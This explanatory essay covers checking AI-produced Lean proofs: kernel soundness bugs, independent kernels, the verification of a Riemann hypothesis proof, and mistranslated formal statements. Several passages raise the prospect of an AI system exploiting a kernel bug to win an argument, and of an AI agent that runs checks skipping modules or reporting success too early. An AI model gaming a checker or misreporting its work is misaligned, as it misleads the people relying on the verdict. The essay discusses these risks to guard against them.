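The assumption about the kernel failed in July 2026. The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a second kernel, accepted it. If two models had been arguing about the conjecture that weekend, the one that called it false could have cited a formal proof accepted by two kernels, and the dispute would have looked settled.

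The "disproof" was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that it exploited a missing check in how the kernel handled certain definitions. In Lean, one can define a type by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a tree can be a label together with a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because the trees occur inside another type, the list. The kernel translates nested definitions into a simpler form before checking them. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its parts used, the parameter disappeared in the translation and the kernel never checked whether it made sense, which made it possible to prove `False`.

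Ordinary code could not trigger the fault, because Lean's front end, which reads what users type, checks the parameter. To trigger it, a program had to pass the definition directly to the kernel. Some people proposed restricting such programs. De Moura thinks this is misguided, because an attacker has other ways around the front end, and the kernel must be able to reject a bad definition by itself.

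On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a small proof of `False` and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release note for the patched version, has the same date. It also reports that the bug worked even through Comparator, which is the most worrying detail for anyone settling disputes.

Bailey's kernel, nanoda, had a different fault. It checked the spot that Lean's kernel skipped but failed to verify a name elsewhere in the expression. Jeremy Chen had reported this, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because he had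 ported that part of the official code.

Adding a second kernel helped less than one might expect because Kumar's prover searched for one proof containing a trick for each checker. If two checkers each fail once in a thousand cases, and the failures are unrelated, both should fail together about once in a million cases. That calculation works for accidental errors, but not for errors a prover can search for.

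Two days before the postmortem, Paulson went further, writing that he knew of no instance in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that turns out not to start either. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched Lean's kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. De Moura lists six fixes for them. According to Lean's later release notes, some of the summer's kernel bugs affected Comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. The AI search found the bugs first, so this isn't quite the kind of instance Paulson meant, but it partly counts against him because nanoda would have stopped a false proof that relied on any one of them.

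Paulson's remedy is a smaller kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for nested definitions, where the bug was. In systems such as HOL Light and Isabelle, developers derive such definitions outside the kernel from a few basic principles, so a mistake in the derivation cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson admits that this is hard work and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. He recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle (a verified version of HOL Light) to anyone who cares most about soundness. But anyone who wants to state a dispute in Mathlib's terms has to stay with Lean, whose developers have responded mainly by adding kernels and proving some of them correct.

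An AI system might exploit a kernel bug to win an argument. Breitner, who works on Lean, calls this concern theoretical in *Riemann con leche* (2026) and has not yet seen an agent try it without being asked to. But he also observes that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, so they are capable of it. The summer's record gives some support to Hales and de Moura's expectation that independent kernels would reject most false proofs that one kernel accepts, but less to the idea that kernel bugs are very rare once AI systems are looking for them.

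### Who wrote the checkers

*Lean4Lean*, the 2024 paper on Carneiro's kernel, lists three ways to guard against kernel mistakes: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. It contributed a reimplementation, on the grounds that soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur where a developer never thought to test.

De Moura explains where Lean's four additional kernels came from.

| Kernel | Who or what wrote it | Language | What it has in common with another kernel |
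|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Lean's developers | C++ | Model for parts of lean4lean |
| nanoda | Chris Bailey | Rust | Lean's logic, but not the official code |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro | Lean | Follows the official kernel closely |
| con-leche | Claude, with Joachim Breitner supervising | Lean | The official kernel checked its consistency proof |
| con-ron | AI, translating con-leche for Breitner | Rust | Same checking algorithm as con-leche |

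Many more checkers exist outside the standard distribution. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, listed 36 in late November 2026, including versions of some of the same programs. One is written in COBOL and another in TeX, the typesetting language. The site runs each checker on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Con-leche and con-ron rejected 94 and declined to judge the other three. Metalean-fast wrongly accepted five, so having many checkers doesn't guarantee that each one is reliable. The tests now also cover bug 14576, which helps catch the same mistake again but provides little information about mistakes nobody has found.

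Con-leche comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. The proof works by interpreting everything in Lean as ordinary sets. Each type becomes a set, and each object of that type becomes a member of the set. Statements are types too, so a proof of a statement becomes a member of that statement's set. `False` becomes the empty set. If every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has such an interpretation, con-leche can never accept a proof of `False`, because that proof would have to be a member of the empty set.

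This also addresses a problem that extra kernels alone cannot. All Lean kernels implement the same logic, so if that logic were inconsistent, they could all accept the same false theorem. The translation into set theory that Hales describes comes from a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner and covers a type theory closely related to Lean's. Con-leche's proof connects the checking program itself to set theory. The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean cannot prove its own consistency.

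The proof doesn't cover the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program. To address this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust version, con-ron, and then used a verification tool to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. Lean's and Rust's compilers are very unlikely to have the same fault, so checking a proof with both programs gives good protection against compiler faults. It doesn't provide an independent check of the algorithm, because both programs use the same one. In the Arena, they decline the same number of valid tests and the same number of invalid tests.

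The case for trusting con-leche is circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. In principle, a bug in the official kernel could have let a faulty consistency proof through. This would lead to a wrong verdict only if con-leche also had a real mistake and the disputed proof triggered it. The Arena's valid test proofs include a 669-megabyte file named after con-leche, which both nanoda and lean4lean accept. If the file contains the consistency proof, as its name and size suggest, the case for con-leche no longer depends on a single kernel.

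Claude wrote con-leche, but this matters very little for the algorithm, because the proof would expose a mistake whether a person or a model had made it. People still have to read the statement of what the proof establishes, just as they have to read the statement in a dispute. Authorship matters more for kernels without a proof, because two kernels by the same model might share a misunderstanding of Lean's rules, much as Carneiro's port carried over a bug from the official kernel.

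### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 went through nearly all of these checks in public. Alpöge released it on 20 November without a readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The case for the theorem therefore rested on 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, or modules.

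Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, from the work that Loeffler and Stoll described, is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Excluding 1 is a technicality, because the zeta function is undefined at 1 in ordinary mathematics but every function in Lean has to return a value.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and published a log on the day of the release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all the modules had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC. The proof's five main theorems, among them the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to Dirichlet L-functions, depended only on the three standard axioms. The 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies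 byte for byte, so nobody had altered a library definition. By about 18:17, Lean's kernel had accepted every module in a replay.

The external kernels nanoda and con-leche worked from an export of the proof, a data file of about 62 gigabytes that contains no code to run. nanoda accepted it in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, using 80 processor threads. A recent version of con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. Lean4lean read the compiled modules instead and at first accepted all but five, or 175,182 modules. Those five reached its default step limit and passed when Sutherland raised it.

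The older versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36 gave no verdict because they did not support one type of definition in the proof. Declining a proof is different from rejecting it, and the difference matters when such a log is used in a dispute. When Sutherland last updated this version of the log, at 22:05 UTC, the official kernel and the complete Comparator run were still processing the export.

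The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, reporting that it met all four criteria that Buzzard had posted on Xena nine days earlier. By then dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same export file. The matching files show that everyone was checking the same proof and that no single computer had corrupted it, but not that the kernels are right. The evidence for that came from the checkers, which by then included the official kernel on the exported proof, con-ron, and several that third parties had written in different programming languages. Comparator and a separate comparison feature in con-leche matched Alpöge's theorem to Mathlib's statement.

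Confirmations continued over the following week. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a fresh check at the University of Waterloo that started from Alpöge's published archive. It included a complete build, the list of axioms, a replay through Lean's kernel and a run of nanoda over 1,484,729 declarations. All four finished without errors on 21 November.

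On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran Comparator on it with six kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron, and the official kernel in both its normal form and a version hardened against memory errors. All six accepted the proof after five hours. Rubinstein's run did not use Comparator's sandbox, which the Waterloo cluster does not allow, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs had the same result.

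The shorter version follows the same argument, so it isn't an independent proof of the theorem. But it does make a hidden exploit even less plausible. An exploit in the original code would have had to get past all of the kernels and then survive a rewrite that removed more than 99 percent of the lines.

Claude had a part in almost every stage: it found the proof with Alpöge and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude to run their checks. Such heavy reliance on one company's models is unusual, and would be a serious weakness if nothing else supported the verdict. But the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean also accepted the proof, and de Moura credits none of those to AI, so leaving out every checker that AI wrote would not change the result.

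A more ordinary risk is that an AI agent running the check can skip a module, misread a log or report success too early. Sutherland published logs and file hashes (short fingerprints that show whether two files are identical), and Rubinstein published scripts, so others can repeat the runs without trusting the agent. Elliot Arledge, for example, rebuilt the original proof separately and ran nanoda on it. In a dispute between two AI systems, it makes sense to require checks that others can repeat, at least one kernel that neither system wrote, and a final run that neither controls.

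For a proof as short as the one about n² + n + 41, a person can do that run on a laptop. Sutherland estimates that repeating the Comparator check of the original Riemann proof takes roughly 100 gigabytes of memory, which limits how many people can check it independently. De Moura reports that one Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines and that people are proposing libraries of more than a billion lines. The current method, exporting everything and rechecking it with other kernels, does not scale to that size.

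## Whether the formal statement is the one in dispute

Comparator can confirm that a proof matches the challenge file, but someone has to write that file first. If the formal statement means something different from the question A and B were arguing about, a valid proof can settle the dispute in favor of the side that is wrong. No kernel can detect this, because the original question is not part of its input.

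### Fermat's Last Theorem with zeros allowed

Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how small the slip can be. It allows zeros, so anyone who denies the theorem can refute the formal version with a = b = c = 0 and n = 3:

```lean
theorem denier : ¬ ∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by
  intro h
  exact h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The proof applies h, the formal version, to those four numbers. The first `norm_num` checks that 3 ≥ 3, and the second checks that 0³ + 0³ = 0³, which contradicts h. The proof uses no `sorry` and no unusual axiom. Every sound kernel will accept it, and so will Comparator if the challenge file contains the same mistake.

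A hasty repair can fail too. Excluding only the case where all three numbers are 0 leaves 1³ + 0³ = 1³. The statement needs both a and b to be positive, and c is then positive automatically if the equation holds:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → n ≥ 3 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The side that denies the theorem now has no proof, while the side that accepts it has Anthropic's 13-million-line proof. Two short conditions in the formal statement determine which side can prove its claim and whether the proof takes two lines or millions.

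An error in translating a claim into a formal statement can favour either side, depending on the error and the kind of claim. Fermat's Last Theorem is a claim about every choice of numbers. If the translation of such a claim covers extra cases, it may become false, which favours the side that denies the claim. If it covers too few cases or states a weaker conclusion, it becomes easier to prove, which favours the side that asserts the claim. When the claim is that something exists, extra cases favour the asserting side, because one of them may be the example it needs.

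### Kinds of mistranslation

Dropping a hypothesis can have the same effect as the Fermat slip, which changes the range of a variable. In calculus, a function whose derivative is zero everywhere is constant if its domain is connected, meaning all in one piece. Without that condition, the function could be 0 on one piece and 1 on another. *Fyan* (2026), a paper about auditing formal statements, describes a Lean statement that was false because it had lost a connectedness condition, although it was originally labeled correct in the dataset.

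A formal statement can omit a hypothesis and still settle the dispute correctly. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) give an example from ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics. Given a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V, the exercise asks for a subspace U that meets the null space of T only at 0 and that T maps onto its whole range. The Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional", a condition they call essential. But the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions if one accepts the axiom of choice, which is among Lean's standard axioms, because U can be any complement of the null space. The Lean version is therefore more general than the exercise and still true, so it would correctly settle a dispute about the exercise.

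Adding a hypothesis to a claim about all cases makes it easier to prove. Model A did this when it added the condition n < 40 while translating its answer about n² + n + 41.

Sometimes a formal statement includes the hypothesis but does not connect it to the conclusion. In a discussion archived by the Lean community, the claim is that 4kxy − 1 never divides xᵐ + yⁿ when all five letters are positive integers. The formal statement names the sum z inside a hypothesis, but Lean's `autoImplicit` feature silently treats the z in the conclusion as a new variable that can be any number. When all five letters are 1, the original claim is that 3 does not divide 2, but the Lean version also implies, falsely, that 3 does not divide 3.

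Contradictory hypotheses are more dangerous because they make a theorem empty. An early statement in CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark, was meant to say that N is the smallest period of a sequence, but it said that no number below N is a period. Lean could easily prove that 0 is a period of any sequence, since shifting by 0 places changes nothing. No sequence with a positive N can therefore satisfy the condition, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption. If A and B each attach their own conclusion to those hypotheses, Lean will accept both proofs. If B's claim is instead the exact negation of A's, A wins whatever its conclusion was.

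Some errors come from library conventions. Mathlib supplies a value where ordinary mathematics has none, as it does for the zeta function at 1. Dividing by zero gives 0, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, and so does taking the real square root of −1. Suppose two models disagree about whether 1/x = 0 has a real solution. It has none, but Lean accepts this:

```lean
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
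```

Wrong definitions are harder to notice, because the statement that uses them can look correct. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote Lean statements for the main results of 50 recent papers and found that experts often leave conventions unstated. A "solution" of a differential equation may be classical, with all the derivatives that appear in the equation, or it may be one of several kinds of weak solution, which satisfy the equation only in an averaged sense. Two models could disagree about whether an equation has a solution because they define the word differently. Lean could then accept a correct proof from each, so whoever picks the definition for the challenge file also decides the dispute.

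A formal statement can also cover only part of the question. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem that asks for an inequality and the cases where equality holds, but its Lean version contains only the inequality. They also report that the AI prover Aristotle proved a weaker version of Erdős problem 124 than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed that the statement was weaker until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

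Finally, the translation may be accurate but the source wrong. A problem in ProverBench, another of the benchmarks they examined, concerns the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. Substituting u = y − 2x turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, whose positive solutions come from u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The problem's text swaps x and u. The printed claim is therefore false, though a model that calls it true may be right about what the writer meant.

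Slips of this kind also appear in leading journals. In 7 of the 50 *Annals* papers, the published theorem was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One theorem bounds a positive quantity by an expression containing log ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is 0 and the inequality fails, so the theorem must assume that ℓ is at least 2. Browning and colleagues corrected such statements to fit the authors' presumed intent, and asked the authors when the intent was unclear. In a dispute, the two sides may disagree about that intent.

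### How much code someone has to read

With Mathlib's definitions, Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, but most recent theorems are harder to state. Browning and colleagues read all 207 papers that the *Annals* published from 2020 to mid-2026 and rated how hard it would be to state each main theorem in Lean. Only 40 got the easiest rating, for theorems that need no new definitions, while 30 got the hardest, for theorems whose definitions would take a major research project to formalize. The team stated 36 of the 40 easiest theorems and none of the 74 with the two hardest ratings. They stated 8 of 13 results in combinatorics, 8 of 54 in algebraic geometry and none of the 16 on topological and Lie groups. Theorems in symplectic or Riemannian geometry often can't be stated yet.

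When Mathlib lacks a definition, someone has to write it, and each new definition can contain any of the errors above. The proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 lines partly because Mathlib has no cycle class map, one of the conjecture's basic ingredients. According to Xena, the file that states the classification of finite simple groups imports more than 250,000 lines from over 900 files, and about 5,600 of those lines matter to the statement.

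The risk of an error grows quickly with length. Suppose that each hundred lines has a 1 percent chance of containing an error that has survived review. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁶, or about 43 percent, in 5,600 lines and about 63 percent in 10,000 lines. The 1 percent rate is invented, and many errors would not change the answer, but a statement of this size needs far more careful reading than one that fits on a page.

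A theorem with a hard proof can still have a short statement. Several of the *Annals* theorems about finite groups have elementary statements, but their proofs depend on the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to over ten thousand pages. Disputes about such theorems suit a proof assistant best, because people can check the statement in minutes and the kernel can check the proof.

### How often formal statements are wrong

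Most measured error rates come from benchmarks for AI provers, which pair each textbook or competition problem with a Lean statement. The older rates are now mainly of historical interest. miniF2F, a set of 488 olympiad-style problems, appeared in 2021, and *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning with Formal/Informal Statements* (2025) reports that people were still finding errors in it in April 2025. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reviewed the whole set and found errors in about 40 percent of the formal statements. Most of the problems were also simpler in Lean than in the original.

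Two studies have examined ProofNet in this way. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, found mistakes in 118 of its 371 entries, or 32 percent. A later audit, *Ground False*, examined 367 entries and found that 104 were mathematically false and another 100 were unfaithful in some other way, for a total of 56 percent. The same procedure gave rates from 4.8 to 60 percent on six other benchmarks.

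Part of the gap between 32 and 56 percent may come from a stricter standard. People disagree about how close a formal statement must be to the original to count as faithful. *Fyan* rechecked 300 statements against a single strict criterion and changed 56 of the labels.

For settling disputes, the 28 percent of ProofNet statements that are false matter more than the 56 percent that are unfaithful, because a slightly different statement often has the same answer as the original. A false translation of a true theorem lets the wrong side win. The opposite failure, translating a false claim into a provable one, hardly shows up in these numbers because benchmarks consist almost entirely of true theorems. It matters in a dispute too, since at least one side is wrong.

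The largest count comes from Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who ran automatic checkers over 13 released versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and reported 4,833 findings. This total can't be read as an error rate, because it counts several versions of the same benchmark separately, one statement can trigger several warnings, and some warnings are false alarms. For instance, 1,518 findings are for possible division by zero, where the checker could not prove that the denominator was non-zero. Only 398 findings come with a machine-checked certificate of a defect. Half of those are axioms in ProverBench that let a solver cite a claim instead of proving it, so they are not mistranslations in the usual sense. FormalMath, the largest of the five benchmarks, had 141 certified defects in 5,560 problems. The true number is surely higher, because the checkers detect only mechanical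 errors.

They also corrected 20 statements with certified defects. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two, so the defects had been lowering their scores.

*ProofGate* examined 635 released proofs from two AI provers, and all of them passed a kernel audit, though 11 relied on compiled code. However, when it automatically compared the Lean statements for one prover with the text of the miniF2F test problems, it flagged 15.2 percent as mismatches. The comparison scores how similar two passages are, which is a crude way to detect a missing condition, but another project's expert labels gave a rate within 1.2 percentage points of that figure.

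The most informative figures from 2026 show how often careful experts make mistakes in formalization. Browning and colleagues wrote their 50 statements by hand over ten months, starting with the easiest, and reviewed each one in depth. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit the files. The audit found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalizations (22 percent), in addition to the 7 papers with missing assumptions. By the time the paper appeared, nobody had reported another mistake, and AI provers had proved 40 of the 50 corrected statements, so those 40 cannot be false.

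Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public library of open problems, contained 3,604 statements on 2 October 2026 and had accepted 511 fixes for mistranslations. Dividing the two numbers gives only a rough rate of mistranslation, because a single fix can cover several statements and some statements can need more than one.

It is less clear how often the strongest models of late 2026 mistranslate a question when they write the formal statement themselves. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written formalizations, carries a notice that Lean's kernel has accepted all of them but that people still need to check that the statements match the papers. If specialists who review each other's work get a fifth of their statements wrong at first, it would be rash to let one model's unreviewed translation decide an important dispute.

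### OpenAI's October release

The 722 papers in OpenAI's release of 6 October cover 372 problems. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code. For about 38 of them (13 percent), the code does not state the paper's main theorem, as with Lech's conjecture, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. Buzzard has the impression that the company released the papers while some formalizations were incomplete. These are mismatches between a paper and its code more than mistranslations, but they equally mislead a reader who sees "Lean" beside a headline result and assumes that the code covers that result.

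Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveyed 38 of the more prominent problems. The survey labels nineteen as having Lean code that covers the headline result, and five as having Lean code only for a companion result. One of the nineteen is the Mahler conjecture, which concerns how small the product of the volumes of a convex body and its dual can be. The papers treat both symmetric and general bodies, but Xie lists Lean code only for the symmetric case, so the code would not settle a disagreement between two models about an asymmetric body. The labels are provisional, because they come from AI readings of the files and Xie did not compile any of the code. OpenAI's catalogue of the formalizations marks their review status as "unchecked".

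OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a protocol for revising the papers. The next day, 7 October, the company withdrew three of them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. A kernel would very likely have stopped a proof that depended on a wrong sign, but the withdrawals are only weak statistical evidence in Lean's favour. All three go back to a single mistake, and about 55 percent of the papers had no Lean code, so a randomly chosen paper would more likely than not have had none.

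### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n on-off switches meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. If the hypothesis is true, the exponent in any algorithm's running time must still grow at least in proportion to n. Disproving it requires an algorithm whose running time is 2 to the power f(n), where f(n)/n tends to 0.

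*Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (Novaknown, 2026) compares what each company announced with what its Lean code proves. The exponents below leave out constant factors.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent in the paper | n log log n / √(log n) | n log log n / √(log n) |
| Exponent in the Lean theorem | n (log log n)² / √(log n) | n log log n / √(log n) |
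| Who compared the Lean code with the paper | Nobody named | AI models |

OpenAI's Lean theorem is therefore weaker than the result it announced, by a factor of log log n in the exponent, and the company acknowledges this in its notes on the code. With L = log n, the exponent divided by n is (log L)/√L in the paper and (log L)²/√L in Lean. Both tend to 0, because any fixed power of log L grows more slowly than √L. Either theorem would therefore settle a disagreement between two models about whether the hypothesis is true, but OpenAI's code would not settle one about whether OpenAI's faster running time is correct.

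Both Lean proofs also measured time on a theoretical machine, while the papers give running times for a model of an ordinary computer. For the usual models, this difference does not affect the disproof. Moving an algorithm from one machine to another raises the running time to at most a fixed power. This multiplies the exponent by a constant, so an exponent that is small compared with n stays small compared with n. But this step was an informal argument outside the Lean code. Carlos Toledo, who was replicating both proofs independently, pointed this out on the day of the announcements and on 6 November reported checks that close the gap for both. According to Toledo's records, Claude agents wrote the bridge between the two models, and some of its steps remain in prose.

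Anthropic's comparison is the more troubling one for settling a dispute. According to the company's paper, AI models wrote the Lean proof, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and AI models compared it with the printed proof. A model that misunderstood a definition when writing it might misunderstand it the same way when reviewing it. Anthropic kept the file with the statement short so people could check it, but at publication it knew of nobody who had.

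Totó Busnello later read both companies' formal statements by hand, without comparing them with the papers. This helps to check the definitions, which matter most to anyone asking only whether the hypothesis is false. Toledo writes that the match between the Lean definition and the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem". That will be true of every formal statement, because the textbook's definition is in English and Lean cannot prove anything about it.

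### The four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture says that any smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is smoothly equivalent to that sphere. Smooth equivalence is stricter than sharing a topology because it requires a reversible map that is smooth, not just continuous, in both directions. A counterexample is called an exotic sphere. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI published six papers in which it claims to disprove the conjecture, along with 296 files of Lean code.

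Reports from that day conflict about whether anyone had run the code. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its AI Disproved the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture*, wrote that the formal proof had never been run. Faisal quoted OpenAI's statement in its upload note that it had not run Lean or Comparator while preparing the upload, and found no public record of a successful build as of early on 5 December. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), published at 20:13 UTC, cites a public build record for the same source code, according to which Lean accepted the central theorem with only the standard axioms and no placeholders.

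The two accounts are consistent if someone built the code during the day. OpenAI's note describes how the company prepared the upload and does not rule out a later build by someone else. So Lean has checked the proof, but a successful build does not show that the Lean definitions of the sphere and smooth equivalence are the intended ones.

Lean accepted only the negation of the conjecture, which requires just one exotic sphere. OpenAI claims much more in the papers, including the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres and an exact value for a geometric quantity called the Yamabe invariant, but states explicitly in its release note that the formal theorem covers neither. According to GeekRadar, specialists are only beginning to examine the papers. The Lean proof also uses a different method from the lead paper. It distinguishes its sphere by counting objects called nonabelian monopoles,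 while the paper uses an invariant built from Khovanov homology, a theory that originated in the study of knots. If two AI systems disagreed about whether the conjecture is true, the Lean theorem would establish that it is false, provided the theorem's definitions are the intended ones, but it would not settle whether there are infinitely many exotic spheres or just one.

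## Ways to catch a mistranslated statement

Lean cannot compare a formal statement with an English question, so every method of catching a mistranslation compares the statement with something else, such as a second formal version or a fact that should follow from it. Disputes make this easier because each side can write its own version before anyone looks for a proof.

### Two meanings of "divisor"

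Suppose someone asks two models whether any whole number greater than 1 equals the sum of its divisors. Model A says yes and gives the example 6, which is 1 + 2 + 3. Model B says no, because the divisors of such a number include 1 and the number itself, which already add up to too much. Each model formalizes the question:

```lean
import Mathlib

def versionA : Prop :=
  ∃ n : ℕ, 1 < n ∧ (∑ d ∈ Nat.properDivisors n, d) = n

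def versionB : Prop :=
  ∃ n : ℕ, 1 < n ∧ (∑ d ∈ Nat.divisors n, d) = n

theorem sameQuestion : versionA ↔ versionB := sorry
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exists", ∑ adds up the numbers d, and ↔ means that each statement implies the other. In Mathlib, `Nat.divisors 6` contains 1, 2, 3 and 6, while `Nat.properDivisors 6` leaves out the 6.

A prover now tries to replace the `sorry`. It can easily prove that B's version implies A's, because the number 6 is enough to prove A's version without assuming B's. It cannot prove the converse, because A's version is true and B's is false. A failed search proves little on its own, so the next step is to try to prove `¬ (versionA ↔ versionB)`. A short proof uses the facts that 6 satisfies A's version and that the sum in B's version is always at least n + 1.

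Each model correctly answered a different question. If A had written the challenge file alone, Lean would have accepted A's proof and the user would have concluded that B was wrong. Instead, the user can see that the versions differ in one definition and say which meaning of "divisor" they intended.

### How well equivalence tests work

Researchers developed these tests for the slightly different job of comparing an AI system's formalization with a trusted reference. Plain logical equivalence is too loose for that. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, point out that "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are equivalent in Lean, because Mathlib proves both. A prover can prove each statement separately and ignore the other, so stronger provers will certify more unrelated pairs. When they asked GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the equivalence of 104 pairs that did not match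 in meaning, two of their four prompts produced proofs that compiled in both directions for 43 and 45 of the pairs, respectively.

This looseness does less harm in a dispute over a yes-or-no question. If Lean accepts any proof that A's and B's versions are equivalent, both are true or both are false, so the verdict is the same whichever version goes into the challenge file. But a loose proof is not evidence that the two sides read the question the same way.

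The BEq tests try to provide that evidence by restricting the prover. BEq assumes one statement and searches for a proof of the other, first in the library and then with a language model that may use only eleven tactics. It also checks that the proof mentions the assumed statement. BEq+, from *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, replaces the language model with a fixed list of strategies. It recognized 48.3 percent of the correct formalizations in ProofNetVerif, a human-labelled set, compared with 30.9 percent for a simpler test that relied on library search.

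BEq+ still accepts some pairs of statements that differ in meaning. *AIProver* (2026) explains that if automation can prove a theorem, then every statement implies it, so BEq+ accepts a special case of an easy theorem as equivalent to the theorem. Li and colleagues address this by reading the finished proof term. They accept only steps that rephrase, specialize or weaken the assumed statement, and they require the proof to use that statement.

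On 1,303 pairs from ProofNetVerif, the researchers' search program recognized 65.6 percent of the equivalent pairs and wrongly accepted none. BEq+ recognized 61.8 percent and wrongly accepted 10. The researchers had changed 102 of the labels, mostly for pairs that their own tools had failed to certify, which raises the measured recall. With the original labels, recall drops to 51.4 percent for their program and 48.8 percent for BEq+. The gap in wrong acceptances was much wider on 100 non-equivalent pairs that they had selected or built to be hard, where BEq+ accepted 54 and their program accepted none. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the proofs and a program audited them, recall reached 81.1 percent on a similar set, again with no wrong acceptances.

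Even the best of these tests fails to recognize about a fifth of equivalent pairs, so a failure means only that someone should look more closely. *AIProver* helps with this by reporting the two directions of the equivalence separately, since a proof in only one direction suggests that one side has made the stronger claim. If the prover can't show whether the versions are equivalent, the dispute can still go ahead, and a proof of the same answer for both versions settles it.

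### When both versions contain the same error

If both models had written `Nat.divisors` and the user had meant proper divisors, the two versions would have been identical and the test would have passed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same limit, since it accepts a candidate that copies a mistake from the reference.

The test catches fewer errors when the models tend to make the same mistakes, just as a second kernel helps less if it shares the first one's faults. If two models always misread the same questions in the same way, the test catches none of their errors.

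The evidence on how often different models make the same translation error is mostly indirect. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, used GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro to grade translations, and Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 that GPT-5.2 accepted. Much of that agreement probably comes from translations that were correct, but Zhang and colleagues warn against treating it as independent confirmation, because earlier research found that different language models' errors are correlated. Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, saw two systems from different developers make the same translation error, sometimes writing a statement whose conclusion was simply `True`. Neither result shows how often two frontier models of late 2026 would misread a question in the same way. It seems sensible to use models from different companies, but it would be a mistake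 to multiply their error rates as if the errors were independent.

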